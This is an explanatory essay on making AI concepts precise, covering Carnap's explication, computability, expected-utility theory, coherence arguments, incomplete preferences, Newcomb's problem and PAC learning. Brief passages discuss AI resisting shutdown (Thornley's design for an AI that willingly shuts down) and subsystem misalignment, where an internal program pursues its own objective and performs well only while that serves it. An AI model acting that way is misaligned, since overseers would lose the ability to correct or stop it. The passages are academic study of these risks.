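# Can AI concepts such as understanding and agency be made mathematically precise?

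## When is a concept precise enough for a science?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as translating a text, playing chess or proving a theorem. Most of its central terms come from ordinary speech. Researchers call a system intelligent or rational, and argue about whether it reasons, is an agent with goals of its own, or understands what it reads. Physics also began with everyday words, such as "hot", "heavy" and "force", which physicists gradually replaced with quantities that fit into equations. Formalisation in AI is a similar attempt to replace an informal concept with a mathematical definition, so that people can prove results about the concept or measure it in a real system.

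Some of this work is old and well established, such as the expected-utility theorem of the 1940s, which gives exact conditions under which a person's choices amount to maximising a number. Other parts are bold and contested, including the formula for intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007.

The ambition to describe intelligence precisely goes back to the field's founding document, a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the four men never defined intelligence. Research groups went on to study particular abilities,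 each with its own theory, and the standard for "intelligence" changed as machines met it.

The conjecture ties precise description to simulation, but neural networks have since shown that a precise description can reproduce behaviour without explaining it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or even trillions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Those numbers describe the program exactly, so anyone who copies them has a machine that behaves the same way. Yet nobody can tell from them what intelligence is, or when the machine will fail. A science therefore needs more than the precision required for simulation. It needs a standard for its concepts as well as for its code.

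### Carnap's requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap supplied the standard that most later writers start from. Carnap (1950), in *O explikaci* (the Czech edition of the opening chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*), gives the name explication to the replacement of an inexact concept, the explicandum, by an exact one, the explicatum. The work starts informally, with examples that show which use of a word is at issue: "salt" as cooks use it rather than chemists, "true" as in a true statement rather than a true friend. Then comes the exact concept. Since the old concept is vague, nobody can prove that the new one matches it, and Carnap thinks it makes little sense to ask whether an explication is correct. One can ask how satisfactory it is, on four counts:

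- similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap tolerates considerable differences;
- exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it to a wider system of scientific concepts;
- fruitfulness: it appears in many general statements, which are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one;
- simplicity: its definition, and the laws that contain it, are as simple as the other three requirements permit.

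Carnap's example is "fish". The everyday word once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls *piscis*: a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills that lives in water. An equally exact concept that included whales would have been closer to ordinary speech, but zoologists chose the narrower one because the animals it covers have far more in common, so more generalizations hold for them. Facts about whales motivated this change in a rule of language, but no discovery had refuted the old usage.

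The requirements are somewhat inexact. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, stresses that all four are matters of degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* adds that Carnap never explained how to count the general statements in which a concept appears, even though trivial rewording can turn any one statement into endlessly many. So the requirements cannot rank rival definitions mechanically, but they do show where a definition is weak, which is most of what we need from them here.

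For AI, we also need to ask a fifth question, whether anyone can measure the defined quantity on a real system. Carnap comes close to asking it when he insists that axioms alone explicate nothing. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic let a student derive 3 + 2 = 5, but infinitely many structures satisfy them, and they don't show how to check that a hand has five fingers. Checking that requires an interpretation of the symbols, such as the one Gottlob Frege and later Bertrand Russell gave by defining the numbers in terms of logic. Measurability requires more than interpretation, because even a fully interpreted definition can specify a quantity that no procedure can measure.

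### From "warm" to temperature

Carnap distinguishes concepts that sort things ("warm"), concepts that compare them ("warmer than") and concepts that assign numbers (temperature). People already used the comparative concept in everyday language before the thermometer allowed them to assign numbers.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, checks the concept of temperature against the list. When one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is usually higher, and similarity requires no more than that. Thermometers provide exact rules for using the concept. The concept appears in the ideal gas law, and both the rules and the law are simple. The fifth question can be answered with the thermometer alone.

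Temperature sometimes conflicts with how warm things feel. Suppose someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows the same reading. People say that they were mistaken about the room, not that temperature is a bad account of warmth. Carnap notes that scientists could have defined temperature so that any two things that feel alike have the same temperature. That definition would have been closer to the old concept of warmth, but it would have made measurements and laws clumsier.

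He also imagines a world in which thermometers work but no important law contains temperature. Scientists there would drop the concept as unfruitful and keep only "warmer than". He says this has happened in psychology, where researchers defined quantities by exact tests but gave them up after failing to find laws connecting the scores to anything else. A number from a well-specified test therefore doesn't guarantee a scientific concept. A good comparative concept may remain even when the search for numbers fails. Brun gives the example of mineralogists, who explicate hardness by which materials scratch which.

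The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this procedure changes the subject. As Pinder reconstructs the argument, everyday concepts serve many purposes besides science and raise puzzles of their own. A treatise on temperature, for example, doesn't settle whether an object that feels warm to one person and cold to another is really either. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, that many such puzzles come from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear when restated in better terms. Each is right about some cases. An engineer who wants to predict when a translation program will fail loses nothing by replacing "understands" with a narrower, measurable concept, but the same replacement may not address what a person wants to know when she asks whether a machine understands her grief.

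### From "effectively calculable" to computable

Mathematicians had long been able to recognise an effective method, such as long division, which a clerk can carry out with pencil and paper, one step at a time, with no insight. Producing such a method is enough to show that a problem has one, but proving that a problem has none requires an exact definition of what would count. By the 1930s logicians needed that definition to answer David Hilbert, who had asked for a method that would decide, for any statement of formal logic, whether it is provable.

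Several definitions of a computable function appeared within a few years. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion of Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations from which the values of a function can be derived. Alan Turing analysed how a clerk calculates and described a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, as long as the work requires. At each step the machine reads one square, and a fixed table determines from the symbol and the current state what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. Emil Post independently described nearly the same device. The definitions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that Church's, Gödel's and Turing's pick out exactly the same functions.

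A computable function is one for which some program gives the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Addition is computable, and so is testing whether a number is prime. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that every "effectively calculable" function is computable in this sense. It is not a theorem, because "effectively calculable" is an informal notion. The different definitions of computability pick out the same class of functions, which is evidence for the thesis, since arbitrary definitions would be unlikely to agree. But they could also agree because they all miss the same thing, and Gödel was unconvinced until he saw Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating.

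The concept immediately led to new results. One was that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. If some program H could do this, one could build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it runs forever, so H cannot exist. Arguments of this kind showed that the answer to Hilbert's question is no.

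Computability does badly on the fifth criterion. No finite series of tests on a machine whose workings are hidden can establish that it computes a given function on all inputs, and every physical computer has limited memory, whereas Turing's machine has unlimited memory. These problems have done the theory little harm because it concerns what programs can and cannot do in principle, and its results are proofs. They would be serious for a science of trained networks, which has to predict how particular machines behave.

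### Policy, environment and description length

Formal work on AI commonly divides the world into a policy and an environment. A policy π(*a* | *h*) gives the probability of each next action *a* after a history *h* of observations and actions. The environment is whatever receives the actions and returns observations. It is modeled as μ(*o* | *h*, *a*), which gives the probability of each next observation *o* given the history and the latest action.

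For example, a heater controller might read "cold" or "warm" once an hour and then turn the heater on or off for the hour. Suppose the next reading is "warm" with probability 0.9 after "on" and 0.2 after "off". One policy is to turn the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". If the first reading is "cold", the sequence on, warm, off, cold follows with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Over the long run, the reading is "warm" about 53 per cent of the time under this policy and 90 per cent of the time under the policy "always on". For a chatbot, the history is the conversation so far, the actions are the pieces of text it produces, and the environment is the person who types the replies.

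The framework is exact and very general, but it doesn't distinguish between systems with the same policy, however different their internal workings. Any concept defined only in terms of policies is therefore a concept of behaviour, which may suit "rational" better than "understands".

Description length is one way to measure simplicity. It is the number of bits in the shortest code or program that reproduces an object. A string that consists of "01" repeated half a million times has a million characters, but a program of one short line prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Description length also depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes it by at most a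 constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. This constant is negligible for long objects but can dominate the description length of short ones.

Like computability, the concept came from several people independently (Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, in the 1960s). It provably fails the fifth test. If a program could compute the description length of every string, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with a description length above a million bits and print it. That longer program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, a contradiction. File-compression software gives upper bounds, but in general no method can certify that a bound is close.

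### Definitions, measures and laws

Much confusion about formal theories of AI comes from failing to distinguish definitions, measures and laws. A definition specifies what a term applies to, and it can be useless, but experiments can't refute it. A measure is a procedure that assigns a number or rank to a particular case, and it can be noisy or biased. A law is a general claim that relates quantities, and it can be false. For example, the ideal gas law implies that heating a gas in a sealed rigid vessel from 300 to 360 kelvin raises its pressure by a fifth. If the gauge shows a different increase, the law or an instrument is at fault, not the definition of temperature.

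Researchers need to keep track of which claims follow from their definitions and which are findings. If temperature meant the height of a mercury column, mercury would expand evenly with temperature by definition, and researchers would learn something about heat only by finding that gas thermometers agree. Similarly, if a researcher defines reasoning as a high score on one AI benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule), then high scorers reason by definition.

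Nguyen's three kinds of rigour correspond roughly to these. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms and basic assumptions. Epistemic rigour turns findings into scientific knowledge, and he looks for it in results that others can reproduce, predict and explain. Operational rigour is reliable performance in practice, measured mainly by benchmarks. He argues that in aircraft design, operational rigour rests on theory that engineers already have. In present-day AI it substitutes for theory, because developers can train a system directly against a score without knowing why the training works. AI also has some laws. For example, a network's error falls in a regular way, over many orders of magnitude, as developers add data and computing power. But this law describes only prediction error, and researchers didn't have to define intelligence to find it.

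Words such as "intelligence" are imprecise. Legg and Hutter collected some seventy definitions of it. *Mathematics of Intelligences* (Abbas, Alharthi and colleagues), a white paper from a 2024 research programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguishes how well a system solves one class of problems from how many classes it can solve. A chess program that beats every human but does nothing else ranks at the top on the first measure and near the bottom on the second. Nguyen suggests that debates would go better with a separate term for each facet of intelligence.

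Carnap split "confirmation" into two concepts, adding support to a hypothesis and making it likely. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 1 to 20 per cent does the first but not the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this split dissolved a paradox in which every statement seemed to confirm every other. Dividing a concept can therefore successfully formalise it, even though the original word is no longer used.

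Nguyen himself is doubtful about how far this can go. He argues that "intelligence" and "understanding" do not function in AI as mass and charge do in physics, because their meanings depend on context and people revise them whenever new systems appear. He regards formal accounts such as Legg and Hutter's as idealisations worth studying, not as foundations. This seems right about how the words are used now, but it is weaker as a forecast. "Warm" would have failed the same test before the thermometer, when its use depended on who was touching the object and where they had just been.

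The one real difference, which Nguyen identifies, is that AI produces the things it studies. Astronomers had to redefine "planet" in 2006 after they found Eris, a body more massive than Pluto. AI developers build new cases themselves every few months, and they train them on the same scores that were meant to measure them. A definition of intelligence or understanding would have to hold up under these conditions, which the definition of temperature never faced.

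## What has decision theory made precise about rational choice?

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results are uncertain. Its central theorem turns comparisons between options ("I'd rather have this than that") into numbers, roughly as the thermometer did for warmth. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the proof in 1947, in the second edition of their book on the theory of games.

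They considered choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a definite probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The expression *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z stands for the lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. To prefer X weakly to Y is to like X at least as much as Y, and to prefer it strictly is to like it more. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the four conditions, or axioms:

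- completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the person weakly prefers X to Y or weakly prefers Y to X (if both, she is indifferent);
- transitivity: if she weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she weakly prefers X to Z;
- independence: if she strictly prefers X to Y, she strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every Z and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1;
- continuity: if she strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

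Her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The proof also shows how to measure *u*. Suppose a woman prefers a day at the sea to a day at the museum, and the museum to a day at home. We give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, then look for the gamble between sea and home that she finds exactly as good as the museum. If it offers the sea with probability 0.7, the museum has utility 0.7. We can now predict a choice she hasn't yet made: she should prefer a 50 per cent chance of the sea (otherwise home) to a 60 per cent chance of the museum (otherwise home), because 0.5 is more than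 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 0.7 doesn't mean that she enjoys the museum 70 per cent as much as the sea. Utility is a summary of her preferences, not a quantity in her head that she consults before choosing. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already maximises it.

### Money pumps and the Allais choices

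One kind of argument for the axioms, which philosophers call a money pump argument, is that people whose preferences violate them can lose money for nothing. Suppose Tom holds a plane ticket to Rome. He prefers Oslo to Rome, Lima to Oslo, and Rome to Lima, and would pay more than $10 for each switch. No utility function fits these preferences, since Rome would need a higher utility than itself. A broker charges him $10 each time to swap Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for Lima, then Lima for Rome. Tom now has his original ticket back and is $30 poorer, and the broker can start again.

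The pump works only if Tom doesn't look ahead. If he knows that the broker will make exactly these three offers, he can see that accepting the second leads back to Rome. He therefore stops at Oslo, having paid $10 for a ticket that he prefers. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson presented pumps meant to work on people who know all the offers in advance, and gave an argument of this type for each of the four axioms. As Thornley stresses, these arguments, unlike the theorem, still depend on substantive assumptions about how people choose.

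The independence axiom faces a different problem, which is that many sensible people violate it. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test in the early 1950s. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the options pay as follows (in the dollar version that textbooks use):

| Ticket | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | nothing | $1 million | nothing |
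| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B because they want the certain $1 million. They also choose 2B over 2A because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If *u*(5), *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the utilities of winning $5 million, $1 million and nothing, the first choice requires *u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0). The second choice requires the reverse inequality because, as the table shows, the two options in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and on the other eleven tickets 1A matches 2A and 1B matches 2B.

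Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same pattern in 1979 with smaller sums. In their experiment, 82 per cent of people chose a guaranteed 2,400 Israeli pounds over a gamble that was slightly better on average, but 83 per cent chose the riskier option once the part of the prizes common to both options was removed. The theory is therefore systematically wrong about how people choose, though it may survive as a standard for how they should. When Allais put the problem to the statistician Leonard Savage, Savage made the pair of choices that the theory rules out, but after arranging the prizes by ticket he decided that he had made a mistake.

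Others defend the choices by describing the outcomes in more detail. They say that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing in a lottery that one would probably have lost anyway. If these are two different outcomes, the choices don't violate the axiom. This is reasonable as psychology, but if we may always split an outcome in two when the choices look inconsistent, no choices can violate the axiom.

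### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, as roulette does, but most decisions don't. Savage's 1954 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* presents as the canonical theory of choice, derives both utilities and probabilities from preferences. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, leaving the umbrella at home means getting wet if it rains and having free hands if it's sunny.

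Suppose Mara can choose between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100 has a number up to *k*. She doesn't mind which numbers she bets on, so each ball has probability 0.01 for her. If she prefers the bet on rain when *k* is 62 and the bet on the urn when *k* is 63, her probability of rain lies between 0.62 and 0.63. An urn with more balls would narrow the range. The method requires that her preference between the two bets doesn't depend on the size of the prize. It also requires that the prize is worth the same to her whatever the weather and whichever ball is drawn, which rules out a prize such as an umbrella that she would value more if it rained.

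Savage proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. The person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility under those probabilities. This makes "degree of belief" precise as well as "preference", because a person's degrees of belief are defined as the probabilities that explain their bets.

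People violate Savage's axioms too. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite. These people seem to be avoiding unknown odds, which a single probability function cannot represent. Some theories use sets of probability functions instead. One is infra-Bayesianism, a recent theory of learning in environments that the learner cannot model exactly.

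### Does every system maximise something?

AI researchers want to apply these theorems to machines, often to argue that a sufficiently advanced system will behave as an expected-utility maximiser and therefore pursue goals relentlessly. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser means little if utility can depend on whole histories, including the system's own actions.

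Take any policy that picks one definite action after each history, such as the heater controller that turns on after "cold" and off after "warm". Define a utility function that awards one point for each hour in which the controller does what this policy prescribes, and none for any other hour. Over a day the policy earns 24 points, and a controller that departs from it even once earns at most 23. So the controller maximises utility. The same construction works for "always on", and for a robot that twitches according to a fixed table. (If some actions end the game early, the function must also pay nothing after the first departure, so that no policy gains by deviating to stay in the game.)

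The axioms rule out some patterns of choice when someone compares many lotteries. But an observer who watches a system act sees only one choice in each situation, and no two situations share the same history. Even Tom's trades are consistent with the axioms, since he might place a high value on histories in which he swaps tickets in circles. Shah concluded that an argument from coherence, meaning consistency of preference, can show that a system has goals only if it adds a premise about what the system's utility function concerns. Grace (2021) argues against this conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, though the "force" in her title is a tendency, which is weaker than a proof that every advanced system will have goals.

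One way to restore the content is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers a world without chance in which only the final state has value. Suppose a lamp can be red, green or blue, and a controller can switch it to any colour at every step but always leaves it alone. If this policy is optimal, red must be at least as good a final colour as green, because the controller could turn a red lamp green but doesn't. Green must also be at least as good as red, because the controller could turn a green lamp red but doesn't. The same reasoning applies to blue, so the policy is optimal only if all three colours have equal value.

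In general, a policy in this setting fails to maximise any non-trivial utility exactly when its choices reveal inconsistent preferences that link all the final states in this way. So the claim "this controller maximises some utility over final colours" can be false, and anyone can test it by starting the lamp in different colours. The result doesn't depend on brokers or money pumps, and it extends to approximately optimal policies. However, the controller must see the current state. If the state is partly hidden, the proof fails because a policy may have reason to store information in the environment for later use.

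A commenter on the post objected that the conclusion depends mostly on the restriction to final states, and that the theorem doesn't show that an advanced system will care about the outcomes we single out. That seems right. Training provides part of the missing argument, because developers usually score systems on results, such as whether a program passes its tests, and this tends to remove behaviour that goes round in circles. But this is an empirical claim, and it could be false of a particular system. The restriction is also too narrow for ordinary values. Someone who wants to keep her promises cares about how she reached the final state. Any attempt to infer a system's values from its behaviour requires a choice about what counts as an outcome.

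### Must preferences be complete?

Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. Authors in AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. The Dutch book theorems concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

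Completeness matters most because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume it. A person can have incomplete preferences even though she always has to choose something. She may lack a strict preference between two options because she is indifferent or because she has a preferential gap, and a small improvement to one option shows which. If she is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, she will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Thornley's contrasting example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave her without a strict preference, in which case she has a preferential gap and her preferences are incomplete.

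The money pump against incomplete preferences starts with her holding the egg and a dollar. She trades them for the album, having no preference between the two, and then trades the album for the egg alone, which leaves her strictly worse off than when she started. But her preferences didn't force her to make either trade. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. He shows that if her strict preferences are transitive, and if she knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them, the policy protects her from every pump against incompleteness without requiring her to act against any of her preferences. She must remember what she turned down, however, so her choices depend on her past as well as on her current options.

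John Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that an agent with preferential gaps still has reason to fill them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) they model incomplete preferences as a committee in which either member can veto a trade. The members, John and David, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

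John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Both can gain by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that anchovy turns up as often as before. Suppose that over many evenings ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. Each man gains 20 points from one change and loses 10 from the other, and the net effect is that ten mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences of this kind will tend to complete them by contract or self-modification. They acknowledge that their committee is oddly short-sighted, since its members think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The argument also requires the members to agree about which trades are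 likely.

Sami Petersen answers them in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent considers whole plans, sets aside those unacceptable by its current preferences, and picks any remaining plan that no other such plan strictly dominated at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that this rule avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, and that with backward reasoning it does so under uncertainty too. He also asks whether the agent would gradually come to act as if it had complete preferences. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water arbitrarily heads for the hay, we can predict after a few steps where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. When options appear that the agent had never considered, it can come to act somewhat more as if its preferences were complete, but Petersen proves a permanent limit on how much.

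The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an AI system that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. Thornley and Petersen have the stronger mathematical case, because an agent can avoid sure losses and keep its gaps. Whether trained systems will keep theirs depends on how they make decisions, which none of these proofs determines. Philosophers doubted completeness long before AI researchers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality governs the judgements a person has but doesn't require her to have one about everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps could be filled without violating the other requirements, particularly transitivity.

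### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory can give two answers even when the preferences are complete, the outcomes are clear and the probabilities are known. The physicist William Newcomb invented an example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Her utility equals the number of dollars she receives.

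Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the action:

- opaque box alone: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000;
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The money is already in the box or not, and her choice can't change that. If *q* is her probability that the box is full, the values are:

- opaque box alone: 1,000,000*q*;
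- both boxes: 1,000,000*q* + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by exactly 1,000, whatever *q* is. Evidential decision theory, by contrast, favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Savage's framework doesn't settle the question, because it starts from a list of states, and the states here can be listed in two ways. If the states are "box full" and "box empty", taking both boxes is better in each state. If they are "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the expected payoff is 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Choosing between the lists requires a rule about how states may depend on actions, and the two theories disagree about that rule. People rarely face predictors this accurate, but a computer program may well face one, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it in advance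 to see what it does.

### Limited time and memory

Expected utility also leaves out the time and computation needed to make a decision. In chess, perfect play is well defined, but no computer can search all the possible games. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of a car's path, which isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for such cases called bounded optimality, which evaluates programs instead of actions. For a given machine and class of environments, the bounded-optimal program has the highest expected utility when that machine runs it, including the effects of any delays. Suppose one braking program takes 0.2 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time, while another takes 4 seconds and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If one case in ten is an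 emergency that allows only a second, the slow program fails in every emergency and succeeds in about 90 per cent of cases overall (0.9 × 0.999), so the fast program is better. On a machine five times as fast, the slow program takes only 0.8 seconds and is the better of the two.

If a machine can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them always meets this standard, which isn't true of perfect rationality. But a designer still has to find that program, and there are 2^1000 programs of just a thousand bits. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, which a program meets if it does as well as the best one when it runs on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. Suppose a program doesn't know its deadline. It can run its method for one second, then start again with two, then four, then eight. Whenever the deadline comes, the last completed run had more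 than a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

In the online exchange *We are confused about agency*, the author thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents but doesn't expect a very clean theory of bounded agents, whose computation is limited. A critic replies that any theory of bounded agents should reproduce the theory of ideal agents as the limits on computation disappear. This requirement is a useful test for a proposed theory, but it gives no reason to think one exists.

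### Agents inside the world

All of this still assumes an agent outside the problem, with fixed options, a model of the world, settled preferences and a single will. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ask what happens when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. They contrast a person playing a video game, who sits outside the game and acts through buttons, with a robot made of the same material as everything around it. They divide the difficulties into four problems.

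The problem of decision theory is what it means to evaluate an action that the agent won't take. A player can ask what each button would do, but a program that knows its own code may be able to prove which action it will choose. Any statement that begins "if I did the other thing" then has a false premise, and logic allows any conclusion from a false premise, as in the five-and-ten problem. Newcomb's problem also involves this difficulty, because the predictor may contain a copy of the agent.

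The problem of embedded world-models arises because the agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold an exact model of everything, especially when the world includes the model itself. Savage's agent needs a list of all possible states, but a real agent has to act before it has thought of them all. Hammond (2025) makes a similar point about economic decisions using what he calls enlivened decision trees, which grow over time in ways that nobody can model in full detail. He argues that this is a more severe limitation than unforeseen contingencies, which economists usually handle by assuming a larger list of states.

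Robust delegation is the problem an agent faces when it improves itself or builds a successor. The successor may be more capable than the agent that has to judge it, so the agent needs grounds for trusting it to pursue the original aims. An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function never faces this problem. Subsystem alignment concerns the agent's own parts. An agent that searches for programs that solve problems well may find one that has its own objective and performs well only as long as doing so serves that objective. The theorems treat the chooser as a single unit, so they cannot describe such a conflict.

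## What can learning theory define and predict about neural networks?

Learning theory studies how a program can get from examples to reliable predictions and how many examples it needs, whereas decision theory takes a person's beliefs as given. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant published the field's standard definition of learning in 1984. It is called PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct".

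Suppose engineers are building a program that flags junk mail. They choose 20 warning signs, such as an unknown sender or a shortened link. A candidate rule is a list of some of these signs, and it flags any message that shows at least one sign on the list. The 2^20 possible lists, about a million, form the hypothesis class H. The program receives *m* messages with correct labels and picks a rule that labels all of them correctly. The error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new message.

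A class of rules is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if there is a learning method that, for every ε and δ above zero, has a probability of at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule with error at most ε after some number *m* of examples. The number *m* can depend on ε and δ, but the same *m* must work for every source of examples and whichever rule in the class is correct. "Approximately" refers to the error allowed by ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unrepresentative sample. Valiant also required the method to run in a feasible amount of time, but much later theory leaves this condition out.

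For a finite class, this many examples are enough:

*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof starts with a rule whose error is above ε. It labels one random message correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels all *m* correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that at least one of them labels all *m* messages correctly is below |H|e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

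For the junk-mail rules, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 370 messages. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 14 messages, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the size of the class. This gives description length a practical meaning, since each extra bit in a rule's description requires 14 more examples. The bound assumes that some rule in the class is perfect. Without that assumption, the company needs about 3,800 messages to be 99 per cent sure that every rule's error on the sample is within five percentage points of its true error.

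The proof also assumes that each message comes independently from the same source as future mail. Kim and Kang (2026) object in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* that no finite record of data can establish this, so a machine that relies on it to learn a true probability is reasoning circularly. The charge of circularity seems too strong, because the theorem is conditional on the assumption, which anyone may doubt. But they are right that the data alone can't verify it.

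### VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite. For example, the class of rules "flag any payment above *t* dollars" has one rule for each number *t*, so ln|H| is infinite, yet the class is easy to learn. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure of a class's size. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every yes-or-no labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

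The threshold rules have VC dimension 1. They can label a single payment either way, but no threshold labels a small payment "yes" and a larger one "no". Rules of the form "between *s* and *t*" have dimension 2, because they can't label three payments of increasing size yes, no, yes. Straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side have dimension 3. The VC dimension doesn't always equal the number of adjustable parameters, though it does in the first two cases. Waves of the form sin(*ax*), with "yes" wherever the wave is positive, have only one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

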